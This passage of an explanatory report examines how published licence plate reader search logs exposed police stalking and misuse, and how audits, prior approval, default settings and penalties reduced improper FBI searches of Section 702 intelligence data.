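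It is harder to say which method has revealed more abuse in total, because leaks about famous programmes attract attention, while the results of a request about a sheriff's use of one device may appear only in a local newspaper. Many disclosures also belong in more than one category, as Stern's does. Requests have worked better against local police, whose purchase orders, emails and training slides are seldom classified. Requesters have also used state records laws to obtain the search logs of licence plate readers.

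Leaks are also a limited remedy because they depend on an insider willing to risk prison. Officials therefore cannot easily judge how likely a leak is, and someone who misuses a database alone may leave nothing for a colleague to leak. Lawsuits are more dependable but take time and money. NOTUS, an American news outlet, describes suing as the last option for requesters who have already faced delays, heavy redactions and appeals. Civil liberties groups and large newspapers can afford to sue, but it is beyond the means of most people who suspect an official of looking them up.

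## What published licence plate search logs revealed and changed

Licence plate readers offer a practical test of what publishing search logs does. The software records every search, officers generally know this, and outsiders have obtained many of the records. Departments were not randomly assigned to have their logs made public, so the evidence comes from individual cases rather than a controlled comparison.

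### From camera to log entry

Flock Safety's cameras sit on roadside poles and send pictures over the mobile phone network. Image recognition software reads each plate, even at night or when the vehicle is moving fast, and records what the vehicle looks like. An officer can therefore search without a plate number. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* gives the example of a green sedan with an American flag sticker. An officer can also put a plate on a "hot list" and get an alert whenever a camera reads it.

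Each licence plate sighting goes into a database with its time and place. Flock's customers own the data from their cameras and can share it. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share data across jurisdictions.

To run a search, an officer enters a plate, a time period and a reason, and the system adds an entry to the log. H.C. van Pelt's article *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (2025), on the website Have I Been Flocked, reproduces some of these entries. They have fields for the officer's name, the agency, the number of camera networks searched, the plate, the reason and any case number. One entry shows that just after midnight on a day in October 2024, someone at the Houston police department searched 5,888 networks for a week of sightings and entered "INV" as the reason.

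A department's own log lists searches by its officers, while its network log lists searches that included its cameras, made by anyone in the country. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that each search stays permanently in the records of every agency whose cameras it covered. By that account, the Houston search left entries in thousands of network logs.

This duplication made searches hard to hide. A police chief who refused to release his department's log could not stop a town in another state from releasing a network log containing the same searches. In Capitola, California, activists used records requests to find searches by the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, according to Ban the Cams' *Georgia police chief, arrested for using Flock cameras for stalking and harassment* (2025), a post on a campaign site.

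### How the logs became public

Most public logs came from requests under state records laws. The website Have I Been Flocked collects them so that anyone can look up a plate. *Cops Are Already Using License Plate Readers to Stalk People* (Hurd, 2026) describes the site's data as leaked, but The Washington Post and the Institute for Justice say that governments released it.

The Institute for Justice's lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, also revealed that three reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason, and nobody noticed.

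Search logs have also exposed uses that an audit for rule-breaking might pass. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained logs showing that an official in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,345 cameras with the note "had an abortion, search for female". The entry had a case number that matched a real file. If department rules allowed the search, it was authorised abuse, and outsiders learned of it only because the official had typed an honest reason.

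### The police chief of Braselton

According to The Washington Post, Michael Steffman searched for his former girlfriend Marci Bakely's licence plate and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times. Bakely could not understand how he always knew where she had been, and she had a mechanic check her car for trackers. In July 2024 Steffman, then Braselton's police chief, told her he had used a "Flock camera" and said he would never look again.

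In August 2025 Bakely asked a court for a restraining order. The judge refused because Bakely had no evidence of current stalking. The evidence was in a search log she could not get, and Steffman headed the department that kept it. She complained to the county sheriff's office, which referred the case to state investigators, and they arrested him in November. He died in April 2026, before a trial.

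Anyone who had read the log would have had reason to ask questions. In *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, van Pelt found 2,707 searches under Steffman's name on 101 days. The searches covered only 42 plates, with four different reasons, and 411 of the searches were for the same plate. These figures do not prove misuse, because detectives sometimes watch one suspect for months. Van Pelt also thought another Braselton officer's record looked more suspicious. But a weekly list of each officer's most-searched plates would have been enough to start an inquiry if someone other than the chief had received it.

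The log does not show whether going to court made Steffman stop. The last search in the public records is from August 2025, the month Bakely filed her request. The Post reports that he stopped then, while van Pelt thinks the available records probably end there.

### Reporters in Florida

In 2026 reporters began looking for the same pattern in other departments' logs. On 6 August a USA Today reporter emailed the police in Sarasota, Florida, about publicly available Flock logs, according to an affidavit described in The Sarasota News Leader (2026). The police later arrested one of their officers.

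Sarasota's department told Sarasota Magazine (2026) that it had used Flock's automated audit tool, which scans searches for suspicious patterns, since its release. But the records available through the tool went back only to 2026. After the reporter's email, the department audited its searches back to December 2020.

Several more cases followed in Florida. A former Fort Pierce officer faces four felony counts after an audit found 382 unauthorised searches (Romano, 2026, *Former Fort Pierce officer accused of using Flock cameras, police databases*). The Institute for Justice says the case came to light after a news outlet contacted the department. In Indian River County, prosecutors charged a sheriff's sergeant after a reporter noticed unusual patterns in public logs. The Vero Beach police put an officer on leave in September after a news outlet asked about misuse. On 2 December, Sutton (2026,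 *Vero Beach officer arrested, accused of misusing Flock camera system*) reported the arrest of a Vero Beach officer over about 360 searches connected to people in his personal life.

Exposure did not always lead to a conviction. Reporters at the newspaper TCPalm noticed about 300 searches by a Pinellas County deputy for a woman he allegedly wanted to date, and he was soon arrested. In November the state dropped charges against a Pinellas deputy whose case closely matches that description (Meszaros, 2026, *Pinellas deputy faces charges of using Flock cameras to spy on ex-wife*).

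The reporters had no inside knowledge of these departments' investigations, but they could find likely offenders by looking for repeated searches, which are much harder to disguise than a false reason. Only someone with access to case files could confirm that a search was improper.

### Who noticed the misuse

The Institute for Justice found that internal investigations initially discovered only a few of the stalking cases on its list, and that most surfaced after victims complained. Most entries omit how the case began. According to the entries dated July 2025 or later, six cases began with an audit, five with a reporter or news outlet, and five with a victim's complaint.

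Even this split overstates the role of internal audits, because an audit often follows a complaint. In Orange City, Florida, complaints prompted the audit that showed Officer Jarmarus Brown had repeatedly looked up three vehicles over about seven months, according to ClickOrlando (2025). In Brevard County, 404 Media reports that investigators found a deputy's Flock searches only after his former girlfriend sent the sheriff's office a letter about his behaviour.

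Some departments found misuse themselves. East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle* reports that a lieutenant in charge of the Flock system in Jerome County, Idaho, noticed many "test" searches, which the sheriff had run to look for his wife's car. Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after Flock's audit tool alerted the department.

Complaints and logs expose different offenders. Bakely became suspicious because Steffman kept texting her about where she had been. A man who tracks a woman's car through plate searches and never mentions it gives her no reason to suspect him, so only someone reading the log is likely to find him.

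### Names removed from the network logs

In December 2025 Flock made its search logs harder to scrutinise. Chris Colwell, a Flock executive, told customers that network logs would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched, vehicle descriptions or free-text reasons. He said this would protect active investigations and keep officers safe. Flock had also removed the codes that stood for individual officers from its public transparency pages.

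The company had good reason to be concerned. A suspect who typed in his own plate and saw a new police search could destroy evidence or leave town. Officers also paste sensitive material into the logs. Van Pelt describes an entry where someone had filled the case number field with a record of a fatal hit-and-run, including the defendant's name and date of birth.

Van Pelt replies that the change prevents stalking victims and other police departments from spotting cases like Braselton's. He also accuses Flock of breaking its promise of a permanent record without consulting the cities that pay for it. The change would also have hidden the reason given for the Texas abortion search. Tom's Hardware's *Several police officers arrested for using controversial Flock AI license plate reader* reports that Flock has repeatedly tried to get Have I Been Flocked taken down.

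One compromise would replace each name and plate with a code that stays the same across entries, so an auditor could still see that one officer had searched for one plate 411 times. However, van Pelt says the site had identified officers from the codes on the transparency pages, so codes alone might not satisfy Flock. Publishing the full log after six months would protect most investigations, but victims would have to wait that long to see it.

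Departments can still trace searches in their own logs, and reporters found the Pinellas pattern in the department's audit data nine months after the change. But outsiders now depend more on the suspect's employer for search records. A woman in Bakely's position would have to ask the chief's department for a record of the chief's searches.

### What the counts include

Published totals of misuse differ mainly because they count different things. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* covers stalking cases, while the Institute for Justice also counts wrongful stops and camera errors.

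| Source | Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock, according to Hurd | June 2026 | 15 | Incidents of police abuse known to the company |
| 404 Media, according to Tom's Hardware | June 2026 | At least 18 | Stalking of romantic partners with Flock |
| The Washington Post | August 2026 | At least 50 | Officers charged or accused, 46 of them over Flock; 26 allegedly spied on partners, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet |
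| Institute for Justice | August 2026 | Over 100 | Stalking, other misuse, wrongful stops and camera errors |
| Institute for Justice | Autumn 2026 | 279 | The same categories |

Flock compares such cases with its 140,000 monthly active users and calls abuse rare. But the cases span several years, while the user figure covers one month. The share of users involved is also a poor measure of the share of searches that were abusive, because a case can involve one search or 10,000. And the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) points out that Flock's safeguards could be catching 95% of violators or 5%.

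Departments that looked closely sometimes found several offenders. The Institute for Justice lists seven employees of the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, who lost their jobs or resigned within about two months. This suggests isolated arrests elsewhere understate the problem, but departments may also look harder when they suspect misuse. To estimate the rate of misuse, researchers would have to choose departments at random and compare a sample of each one's searches with its case files.

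### Why officers misused a system they knew was logged

In Orange City, a colleague sitting near Brown in a patrol car looked at Brown's screen and saw a picture of Brown's former girlfriend's car. The colleague told him to stop because he could get in trouble. Brown said he knew and would stop. Court records obtained by 404 Media show that Brown looked up her plate at least 69 times, her mother's 24 times and her father's 15 times. He later called himself "dumb" and blamed his emotional state.

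Brown had time to think before each search, but jealousy apparently outweighed his fear of trouble. He also had little reason to expect a review. An officer in Katy, Texas, allegedly searched for his former partner more than 2,000 times in 11 months. If each search had carried an independent 1% chance of detection, his chance of making 2,000 searches undetected would have been about two in a billion. Even with a 0.1% chance of detection per search, he would have had only a 14% chance of avoiding it. The simplest explanation is that nobody was reading the log for most of that time.

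A former officer in Niceville, Florida, who ran 192 improper searches, told The Washington Post that "pretty much everybody" in the department misused the system and that managers should have audited it more. His former chief replied that an audit had found only one offender.

Vague reasons further reduced officers' risk of being caught misusing the system. In Joplin, Missouri, the campaign group DeFlock Joplin found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case. An officer there ran 542 "test" searches in ten months to track his wife's car and another vehicle, and the police investigated only after residents reported the pattern. More detailed reasons would not necessarily have helped. A Florida officer cited offences such as road rage, theft and drug possession as reasons for searching for his wife's car, according to WSB-TV, an Atlanta television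 station. Investigators found that she had never been part of a criminal investigation.

Weak penalties explain less of the misuse than the low chance of being caught. The Institute for Justice reports that nearly all the officers on its stalking list faced criminal charges and lost their jobs. The list omits cases that departments settled quietly, so it overstates how often misuse leads to punishment, but an officer whose misuse becomes known has a lot to lose. In the deterrence formula, the loss if caught (L) was high, while the chance of being caught (p) was close to zero. Many of the arrests came in the second half of 2026, too late to deter anyone searching in 2024.

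If fear of detection deters misuse, misuse should now fall. In one discouraging early case, a deputy in Jackson County, Indiana, allegedly looked up his former girlfriend more than 2,000 times between January and August 2026, after Steffman's arrest had made the news. But a single case cannot show a trend, and most of the Florida arrests came later.

### Discipline and cancelled contracts

Publicity led many departments to act, but penalties still depend heavily on where an officer works. A Texas officer who allegedly searched for one plate 165 times got a ten-day suspension. An Indiana deputy accused of more than 6,000 illegal searches faces over 400 felony charges. *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers* (Parks, 2026) reports that after the five came under suspicion, their chief said the conduct had "crossed into criminal" territory. Brown received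 five years' probation and a $618 fine. Idaho's attorney general did not prosecute the Jerome County sheriff, partly because state law does not make misuse of plate readers a separate crime.

Departments have sometimes failed to apply the simplest sanction, removing access. An officer in Akron, Ohio, kept searching Flock while he was on leave after a fatal shooting, and did so again after he was accused of sexual assault.

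More than 50 agencies or jurisdictions cancelled, suspended or rejected camera contracts, or switched off their cameras, between January and mid-August 2026, according to a tracker that Rankin and Lauer cite. That is under 1% of the more than 6,000 communities where Flock says it operates, but Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) describes opposition from across the political spectrum. In Pflugerville, Texas, officials shut down and covered the cameras after a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data.

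These decisions are the clearest effect of publishing the logs. Voters and councils could object to the system itself without proving that a particular officer had broken a rule. When a city switches off its cameras, it ends both their misuse and their legitimate use.

### Limits on sharing and new laws

Search logs also led cities to restrict outsiders' access, especially for immigration enforcement. Capitola, California, stopped sharing its data widely and now considers requests case by case. Mountain View, also in California, suspended its system after an audit found that federal agencies had accessed one of its cameras, according to the campaign tracker Fuck Flock.

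Flock added technical limits. Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* describes a filter that returns no data if a search contains a blocked keyword, and a menu from which officers must choose an offence. Under changes Flock announced in August 2026, a city can also decide which offences outside agencies may search for. These filters stop officers who state their purpose honestly, but an officer who wants to help immigration agents can choose another offence. Van Pelt also says Flock does not log blocked attempts. If so, the log omits the searches an auditor would most want to see.

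State laws remain uneven. Thirteen states require police to audit plate reader searches, according to a count by New York University's Policing Project cited in The Washington Post, which also reports that at least eight make misuse a crime. A new Washington state law limits data storage to 21 days, bans collection near clinics and places of worship, and forbids use for immigration enforcement, according to the campaign tracker. Republicans in Congress introduced at least two bills in July 2026 to restrict the technology. Even a clear rule can fail because of technical problems. In Bangor, Maine, cameras from another company kept data beyond the state's 21-day limit, and the company's technicians could not fix the problem.

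### Automated audits and case codes

Flock introduced its audit tool in April 2026 (Georgia CEO, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance*, 2026). The tool looks for signs such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of activity at night. Flock will not disclose the exact criteria because it says offenders could use them to avoid detection (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The concern is fair, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what the tool misses.

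About a quarter of agencies had turned on the Flock feature by early August, and WSB-TV reported later that month that more than a third had. Flock plans to make it compulsory by 1 January 2027. The system will then lock out a user whose searches look abnormal until the department has reviewed those searches. Officers will also have to enter a case code before searching, and emergency overrides will be flagged for review.

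A lockout could stop a stalker after ten searches instead of 2,000, but a department still has to conduct the review. *Clocking Flock*, an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, notes that many of the changes depend on customers enforcing them. Case codes will help most if the software checks that the plate is relevant to the case, because otherwise an officer can enter a valid case number from an unrelated burglary.

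Flock Safety's *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* also announces a cut in the default storage period from 30 days to seven, although existing customers may keep their current limits. This reduces what an officer can learn from one search, but it does little against someone who searches every day, because he can keep his own record of what he finds.

Flock says that more misuse was identified after it introduced the tool. That is evidence that the tool helps catch offenders, but it does not show that the tool deters them.

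### Logs, warrants or removal

Langley regards some misuse as inevitable and wants officers to know that Flock will help hold them accountable afterwards. He says it isn't the company's job to "police the police", and he weighs the abuse against the more than a million criminal investigations that Flock says it supported in a year. But Flock already affects how well others can oversee officers, because it decides what the logs contain and which safeguards are optional.

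Police users worry most that limits on searches will slow them down and deter legitimate use. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and technology companies, told The Washington Post that officers usually need plate data quickly and that strict limits could "chill" its use altogether. Chuck Wexler, who heads a police research organisation, expects department policy to do more than changes by the company.

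Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, calls Flock's August changes "window dressing" because officers still decide whom to search for and when. He wants judges to make that decision by issuing warrants. This would address the main weakness of a log, which is that people read it only after the search. Brown could not have shown a judge any reason to follow his former girlfriend's parents. An officer could still lie in a warrant application, but he would have to invent a case and sign his name to it before seeing any data.

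The harm from requiring warrants would depend on which searches needed them. Waiting for a judge before checking for a car that has just left a kidnapping could do real harm, while a request for a month of one person's movements can usually wait an hour. A rule that required warrants only for these longer histories, with an emergency exception subject to later review, would answer much of Quinn's objection. Officers could still misuse quick searches, because someone who checks a plate 16 times a day, as one Wisconsin deputy allegedly did, can track a driver without requesting a month of history.

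Some opponents want the cameras removed. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) argues that Flock's changes do not address the fundamental dangers of the technology, and that companies should not decide how much privacy people get. Watford (2026), reporting for Stateline, describes lawmakers across the political spectrum pushing for new restrictions. Removing the cameras is the only option that does not depend on an auditor, a police chief or a judge doing the job well. Whether removal is worthwhile depends on how many crimes the police solve only because of the cameras, which Flock's total of investigations "supported" does not measure.

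## How audits, courts and search controls changed FBI use of foreign intelligence data

Most of the safeguards that cities have debated for licence plate readers already apply to FBI searches of one large store of intercepted messages. Staff must write down a reason, a lawyer must approve many searches in advance, and auditors read the search log every week. The FBI added these controls one after another between 2019 and 2024, while Justice Department lawyers kept counting violations, so its record gives some idea of which controls worked.

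### The data and the search rule

The data comes from surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets the government target foreigners it believes are outside the United States and likely to have useful intelligence, and make American phone, email and internet companies hand over their communications. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling the data, but no judge approves individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net, cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

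The government may not target a "US person", which means an American citizen, a permanent resident or an American company or association. But if an American emails a target, the agencies collect that email. An FBI employee can then search the stored data for the American's name, phone number or email address. The search can bring up an American's private messages without a warrant, although it collects nothing new.

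The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its full national security investigations. Between 1,500 and 2,500 employees searched this data in the year from April 2024, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), a report Congress ordered from the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

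A search has to pass a three-part test. Its purpose must be to find foreign intelligence, specific facts must make it reasonably likely to find some, and its terms must be narrow enough to avoid bringing up much else. Searching for an American's number found in a foreign terrorist's phone could probably pass, but running a list of names just to see whether anything bad turns up would fail.

### Who reads the log

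When an employee labels a search as one for a US person, the system records the search term, the date, the employee and the written reason. The FBI sends these logs every week to lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division. Unlike Milwaukee's civilian commission, these lawyers can check the written reason against the investigation behind it by questioning the employee and asking for supporting documents. A small FBI audit office reviews the same searches separately.

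The lawyers must report every violation they find to the surveillance court and to Congress. The court can order changes or refuse to approve the next year's rules, and Congress decides whether the law continues. The public gets yearly totals and censored versions of some court opinions, often months late. Ordinary people whose names the FBI searches cannot see the log. But since 2024 the FBI has had to tell members of Congress when it searches for them, unless this would impede an investigation. It gave no such notices in the first year.

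### Five years of reported violations

Reviewers found few serious problems at first. From about 2016 they saw a growing number of improper searches, many by employees who misunderstood the test for a proper search. A bulk search tool multiplied the mistakes, since one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It also noted that three other intelligence agencies required written reasons for searching for information about Americans, while the FBI did not.

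The FBI began requiring reasons for searches in 2019, but let employees pick one from a menu. It also issued new guidance and training, and set up the audit office in 2020. Even so, reviewers kept finding serious violations in 2020 and 2021. FBI employees searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They did so without specific facts suggesting that the searches would find what the rules allowed them to look for.

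The court's criticism grew sharper in September 2021, when it called the FBI's reading of the test "unreasonably lenient" and doubted that picking a reason from a menu counted as stating facts. The FBI had also reported that over a three-month period it ran no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, which the court said "strains credulity".

For about five years, expert reviewers read samples of the log and reported their findings to a court with real power over the FBI, yet the violations continued. This was partly because many employees did not know they were doing anything wrong, so fear of an auditor could not deter them. Until 2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user excluded it, so employees could search the data without realising it. The FBI had chosen this default so that staff would be less likely to miss a threat.

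Employees who did know also had little reason to worry. Reviewers examined only a fraction of searches and often asked about them weeks or months later. In 2023, members of Congress were still asking what consequences, if any, the FBI had imposed on offenders.

### The changes from 2021 to 2024

The main reforms came in quick succession, and most of them followed pressure from outside the FBI.

| Date | Change | Source of pressure | Inspector General's view of its effect |
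|---|---|---|---|
| June and August 2021 | Systems leave out Section 702 data unless the user asks for it | Justice Department leaders | Major reduction in violations |
| June 2021, extended September 2023 | A lawyer approves bulk searches, at first only those of 100 or more terms | Voluntary, after repeated violations | Better compliance |
| Autumn 2021, tightened September 2023 | Users explain each search for a US person in their own words | The surveillance court | Probably helped |
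| March 2022 | Senior officials or lawyers approve searches involving politicians, journalists and religious figures | Justice Department leaders | Probably helped |
| June 2023 | Penalties increase with each negligent violation | Congress | Probably helped |
| April 2024 | A lawyer or supervisor approves every labelled search for a US person, and the Justice Department audits all of them | Congress | Probably helped |

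At first, the FBI let employees run a search before writing their reason for it, but required the reason before they opened the results. Some found ways to read the results without giving a reason, so in September 2023 the FBI made them write it before the search would run.

The penalties begin with retraining and suspension of access. After a second negligent violation within two years, the employee must also sit in on a Justice Department review, and a lawyer must approve all of his searches for between two weeks and a year. A third leads to a review of whether he should keep his access. Suspected deliberate or reckless violations go to the FBI's internal investigators.

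The 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act made most of these policies legal requirements. It also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must preserve or disclose in court cases. The law allows supervisors to approve searches for US persons, but the FBI has so far left approval to its lawyers.

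### How far violations fell

The share of reviewed searches that failed the three-part test fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after the 2024 law. In that year, reviewers examined 9,089 labelled searches for US persons and found that 127 (1.4%) broke the rules. Only 68 of these failed the test. Most of the others met it but lacked a lawyer's approval, often because the requirement was only weeks old.

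Few of the 68 failures look like abuse. In 37, the employee mistyped the search term, and in 13 the search was broader than the lawyer had approved, usually because the employee forgot to apply a limit. The other 18 searches, about one in 500, lacked enough facts to justify them.

The FBI figures are stronger evidence than the counts of police officers caught misusing licence plate readers, which can rise because more people are looking. FBI reviewers went from checking samples to checking every labelled search, which should have increased the number of violations they found, but the number fell from several thousand across 2022 and 2023 to 127. Unless employees moved their improper searches to where reviewers could not see them, actual violations must have fallen too.

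The percentages are less reliable than they look. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report from a federal watchdog with too few members left to vote on it, warns that the earlier rates came from selected field offices over short periods. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the violation rate for all searches was 5.29%, but would have been 1.61% without one analyst's mistakes.

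The old violation totals overstate how many people the FBI had no good reason to search for, because if two phone numbers in a bulk search of 50 failed the test, the reviewers counted all 50 as violations. The rules have also changed. In one set of reviews covering 10,667 searches labelled as foreign, 43 of the 149 violations came from one employee who was looking for spam emails to mark as unimportant. The court has since approved a rule that allows such searches.

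The Inspector General relied on the Justice Department lawyers' judgements rather than checking individual searches. The report also covers only one year under the new law, so the Inspector General declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

### Which changes made the difference

The FBI introduced so many reforms within a few years that the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each. But the failure rate had already dropped by two thirds by 2022, so the penalties of 2023 and the universal approval rule of 2024 cannot explain that first improvement. It most likely came from the new default, the approval of bulk searches, written reasons or better training.

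The FBI's own audit office also found that compliance improved, from 82% of sampled searches meeting the test in the year to March 2021 to 96% between July 2021 and March 2022. Some of the increase may come from changes in how the auditors judged searches, because Justice Department lawyers thought the auditors understood the test better the second time.

The new default probably did the most to reduce accidental searches. FBI searches for US persons fell by 86%, from 852,894 in the year to November 2020 to 119,383 in the year to November 2022, though the approval rule for bulk searches began in the same month as the new default and must account for some of the fall. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported a 93% fall between the first and second halves of 2021, from 3.17 million to 223,000. That comparison is less fair because nearly all of the first figure came from a few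 bulk searches by one user, who was looking for possible American victims of Russian hacking.

A default setting works without making anyone more visible and without detection or punishment. Visibility helped by showing reviewers why so many searches were going wrong. They found that some employees did not know they were searching Section 702 data, traced the problem to the software, and reported it to people who could order a change. The log was more useful for finding this fault than for deterring employees from misusing the system.

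Prior approval seems to have worked best for bulk searches. Reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches in bulk jobs between 2019 and 2021. After lawyers began approving every bulk job in September 2023, the Inspector General counted only two that failed the test. Approval is less useful against careless typing, because an employee can still enter the wrong phone number after a lawyer has approved the right one.

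Searches that involve politicians or journalists need approval from the FBI's deputy director. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said that he read each request closely and turned several down, some because of how they would look and others because the FBI could get the information in less intrusive ways. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. Nobody can check these accounts, because the FBI records only the requests that the deputy director approves. The Inspector General recommended keeping a list of all requests, which could be a simple spreadsheet, but the FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. Without such a list, an auditor cannot easily tell whether a deputy director reviews requests carefully or approves them all.

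The 2024 law also bars political appointees from approving these searches. The FBI counts only its director as a political appointee, so the ban did not apply to Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025 and had not been a career FBI employee. Bongino declined to be interviewed for the review. Searches in the politically sensitive categories, which also include religious figures, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the increase to operational need and greater familiarity with the rules, but said it had not formally studied the reasons.

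The effect of penalties is the hardest to judge. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases under the new procedures and found negligence in six. Five employees had applied the test thoughtlessly, and the sixth had labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason. The FBI referred one other employee for investigation of possible deliberate or reckless misconduct over searches about journalists. No employee had a second finding of negligence. This is consistent with a quick response stopping known offenders, as the warning emails did at the hospital, but six people are too few to prove it.

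The FBI's experience is also weak evidence about officers who search for former girlfriends, because the documented violations were mostly mistakes, shortcuts and overly broad investigations. Better software and clearer instructions can prevent many of those, but they are less likely to stop a stalker, who already knows his search is wrong.

### What the log leaves out

The Justice Department's reviewers cannot open the FBI's search systems. They read the logs that the FBI sends them, so they miss any search the software does not record unless they happen to see someone run it.

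This happened with a tool called the participants filter, which the FBI's main search system had included since 2014. After running a search, an employee could use the filter to pick one person from a list of people who had been in contact with a target, and read that person's messages. Because the system did not count this as a new search, it did not require a reason or a lawyer's approval, and it kept no record of the filter's use.

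Reviewers noticed the filter in August 2024 while visiting an FBI field office. They decided in February 2025 that using it counted as a search, and the FBI switched it off that month and later restored it with the usual prompts and a log. By then the filter had existed for more than ten years, including the period when the FBI's compliance appeared to be improving most.

The harm may have been small, because the filter normally showed only part of what the first search had already found. For that reason, the reviewers thought most uses of the filter would have passed the test if the first search did, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board considers the risk to privacy minimal. But an agent with good grounds to search a foreign target's messages could have used the filter to pull out everything one American had written to the target, without explaining why that American mattered.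 Nobody can now find out how often this happened.

The court discussed the filter in a March 2025 opinion. It reportedly raised concerns about such tools again in March 2026, when it approved the programme for another year, but the government had not published the 2026 order by early December.

The full audit also misses mislabelled searches, because it covers only those that employees themselves label as being for a US person. Reviewers check samples of the rest, and in the year after the 2024 law they found that 0.6% of the searches labelled as foreign were really for US persons. One employee using outdated guidance accounted for more than half of these. At that rate, 100,000 searches labelled as foreign would include about 600 for US persons, most without a lawyer's approval.

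The audits also depend on staff. When the Inspector General examined the FBI's audit office, the unit that checks these searches had three employees and three contractors, and more than a dozen posts were vacant. The office had lost its independent status inside the FBI, and its head had resigned. The Justice Department's legal duty to audit every labelled search was due to end by 20 April 2026. The Inspector General urged the department's lawyers to keep auditing anyway, because they are independent of the FBI and know the rules better than the FBI's auditors.

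### Fewer searches: less abuse or too much caution?

The number of searches fell faster than the violation rate. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, lists the FBI's yearly totals of searches for US persons as 119,383 in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. These totals count each search term once, so they are lower than the number of searches the auditors reviewed.

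In April 2024 the surveillance court welcomed the "striking" decline in searches and said that this alone showed the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy. On this reading, the new rules made employees think before searching, and they stopped running unnecessary searches.

Several officials at the FBI and the Justice Department feared that employees were also skipping searches they should run and could miss a threat. They blamed the paperwork, the repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of punishment. Some employees called losing access "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cites anecdotal reports that some employees were reading through the data by hand to avoid running a search.

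A fall in misuse cannot be the main reason the FBI ran about 51,600 fewer searches in 2024 than in 2023. Even if 5% of the 2023 searches had broken the rules, a higher rate than the 3.1% of reviewed searches that failed the test in 2022, there would have been about 2,900 violations. Eliminating all of them would still leave more than 90% of the drop made up of lawful searches.

But a lawful search is not necessarily useful. Many searches find nothing, and an employee who has to write a justification and wait for a lawyer will reasonably skip searches that are unlikely to succeed. Witnesses used the phrase "the juice is not worth the squeeze". Americans gain some privacy when the FBI drops a pointless search of their messages, even if the search would have been legal.

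The FBI's searches seem to have fallen more because of the new rules than because of any drop in threats. Searches for US persons by the three other agencies with access to the data roughly doubled, from about 3,800 in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024, mostly because the National Security Agency (NSA) was responding to terrorism and cyberattacks. The comparison is rough because those agencies do different work from the FBI.

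Fear of punishment could also influence employees more than six findings of negligence suggest. Employees ran an average of four to six labelled searches in the year after the 2024 law. If 1.4% of searches break a rule and mistakes are spread evenly, an average employee has a 5% to 8% chance each year of at least one violation. The FBI will probably decide the violation was an innocent mistake, but witnesses said the process sometimes left people waiting for months. The government's fact sheet says that anyone involved in a violation loses access immediately until the review is over. The Inspector General found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it for simple errors, but employees who have read only the fact sheet might well avoid a search they weren't sure was allowed.

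Yet none of the employees who ran searches told the Inspector General that they were reluctant to search. They said they had heard of colleagues who were. They may not have wanted to admit their own reluctance, or many of them may have heard the same few stories.

The increase to 7,413 searches in 2025 might mean that employees were regaining confidence, but the total may also include searches that earlier totals left out, because the participants filter now creates log entries. Searches made only for evidence of a crime also rose, from 114 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, which the FBI connected with its duty to disclose material in criminal cases. The 1,081 figure includes duplicates, but these searches could account for up to half of the overall increase.

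Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied the decline systematically. Researchers could give experienced analysts a random set of case files from 2022 and 2025, with the dates removed, and ask which Americans they would have searched for. If the FBI had skipped many more of the analysts' chosen searches in 2025 than in 2022, the officials' concern would be justified. If it had mainly skipped searches that the analysts also thought pointless, the new rules would have protected privacy with little harm to investigations.

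### The lapse of the law and the fight over warrants

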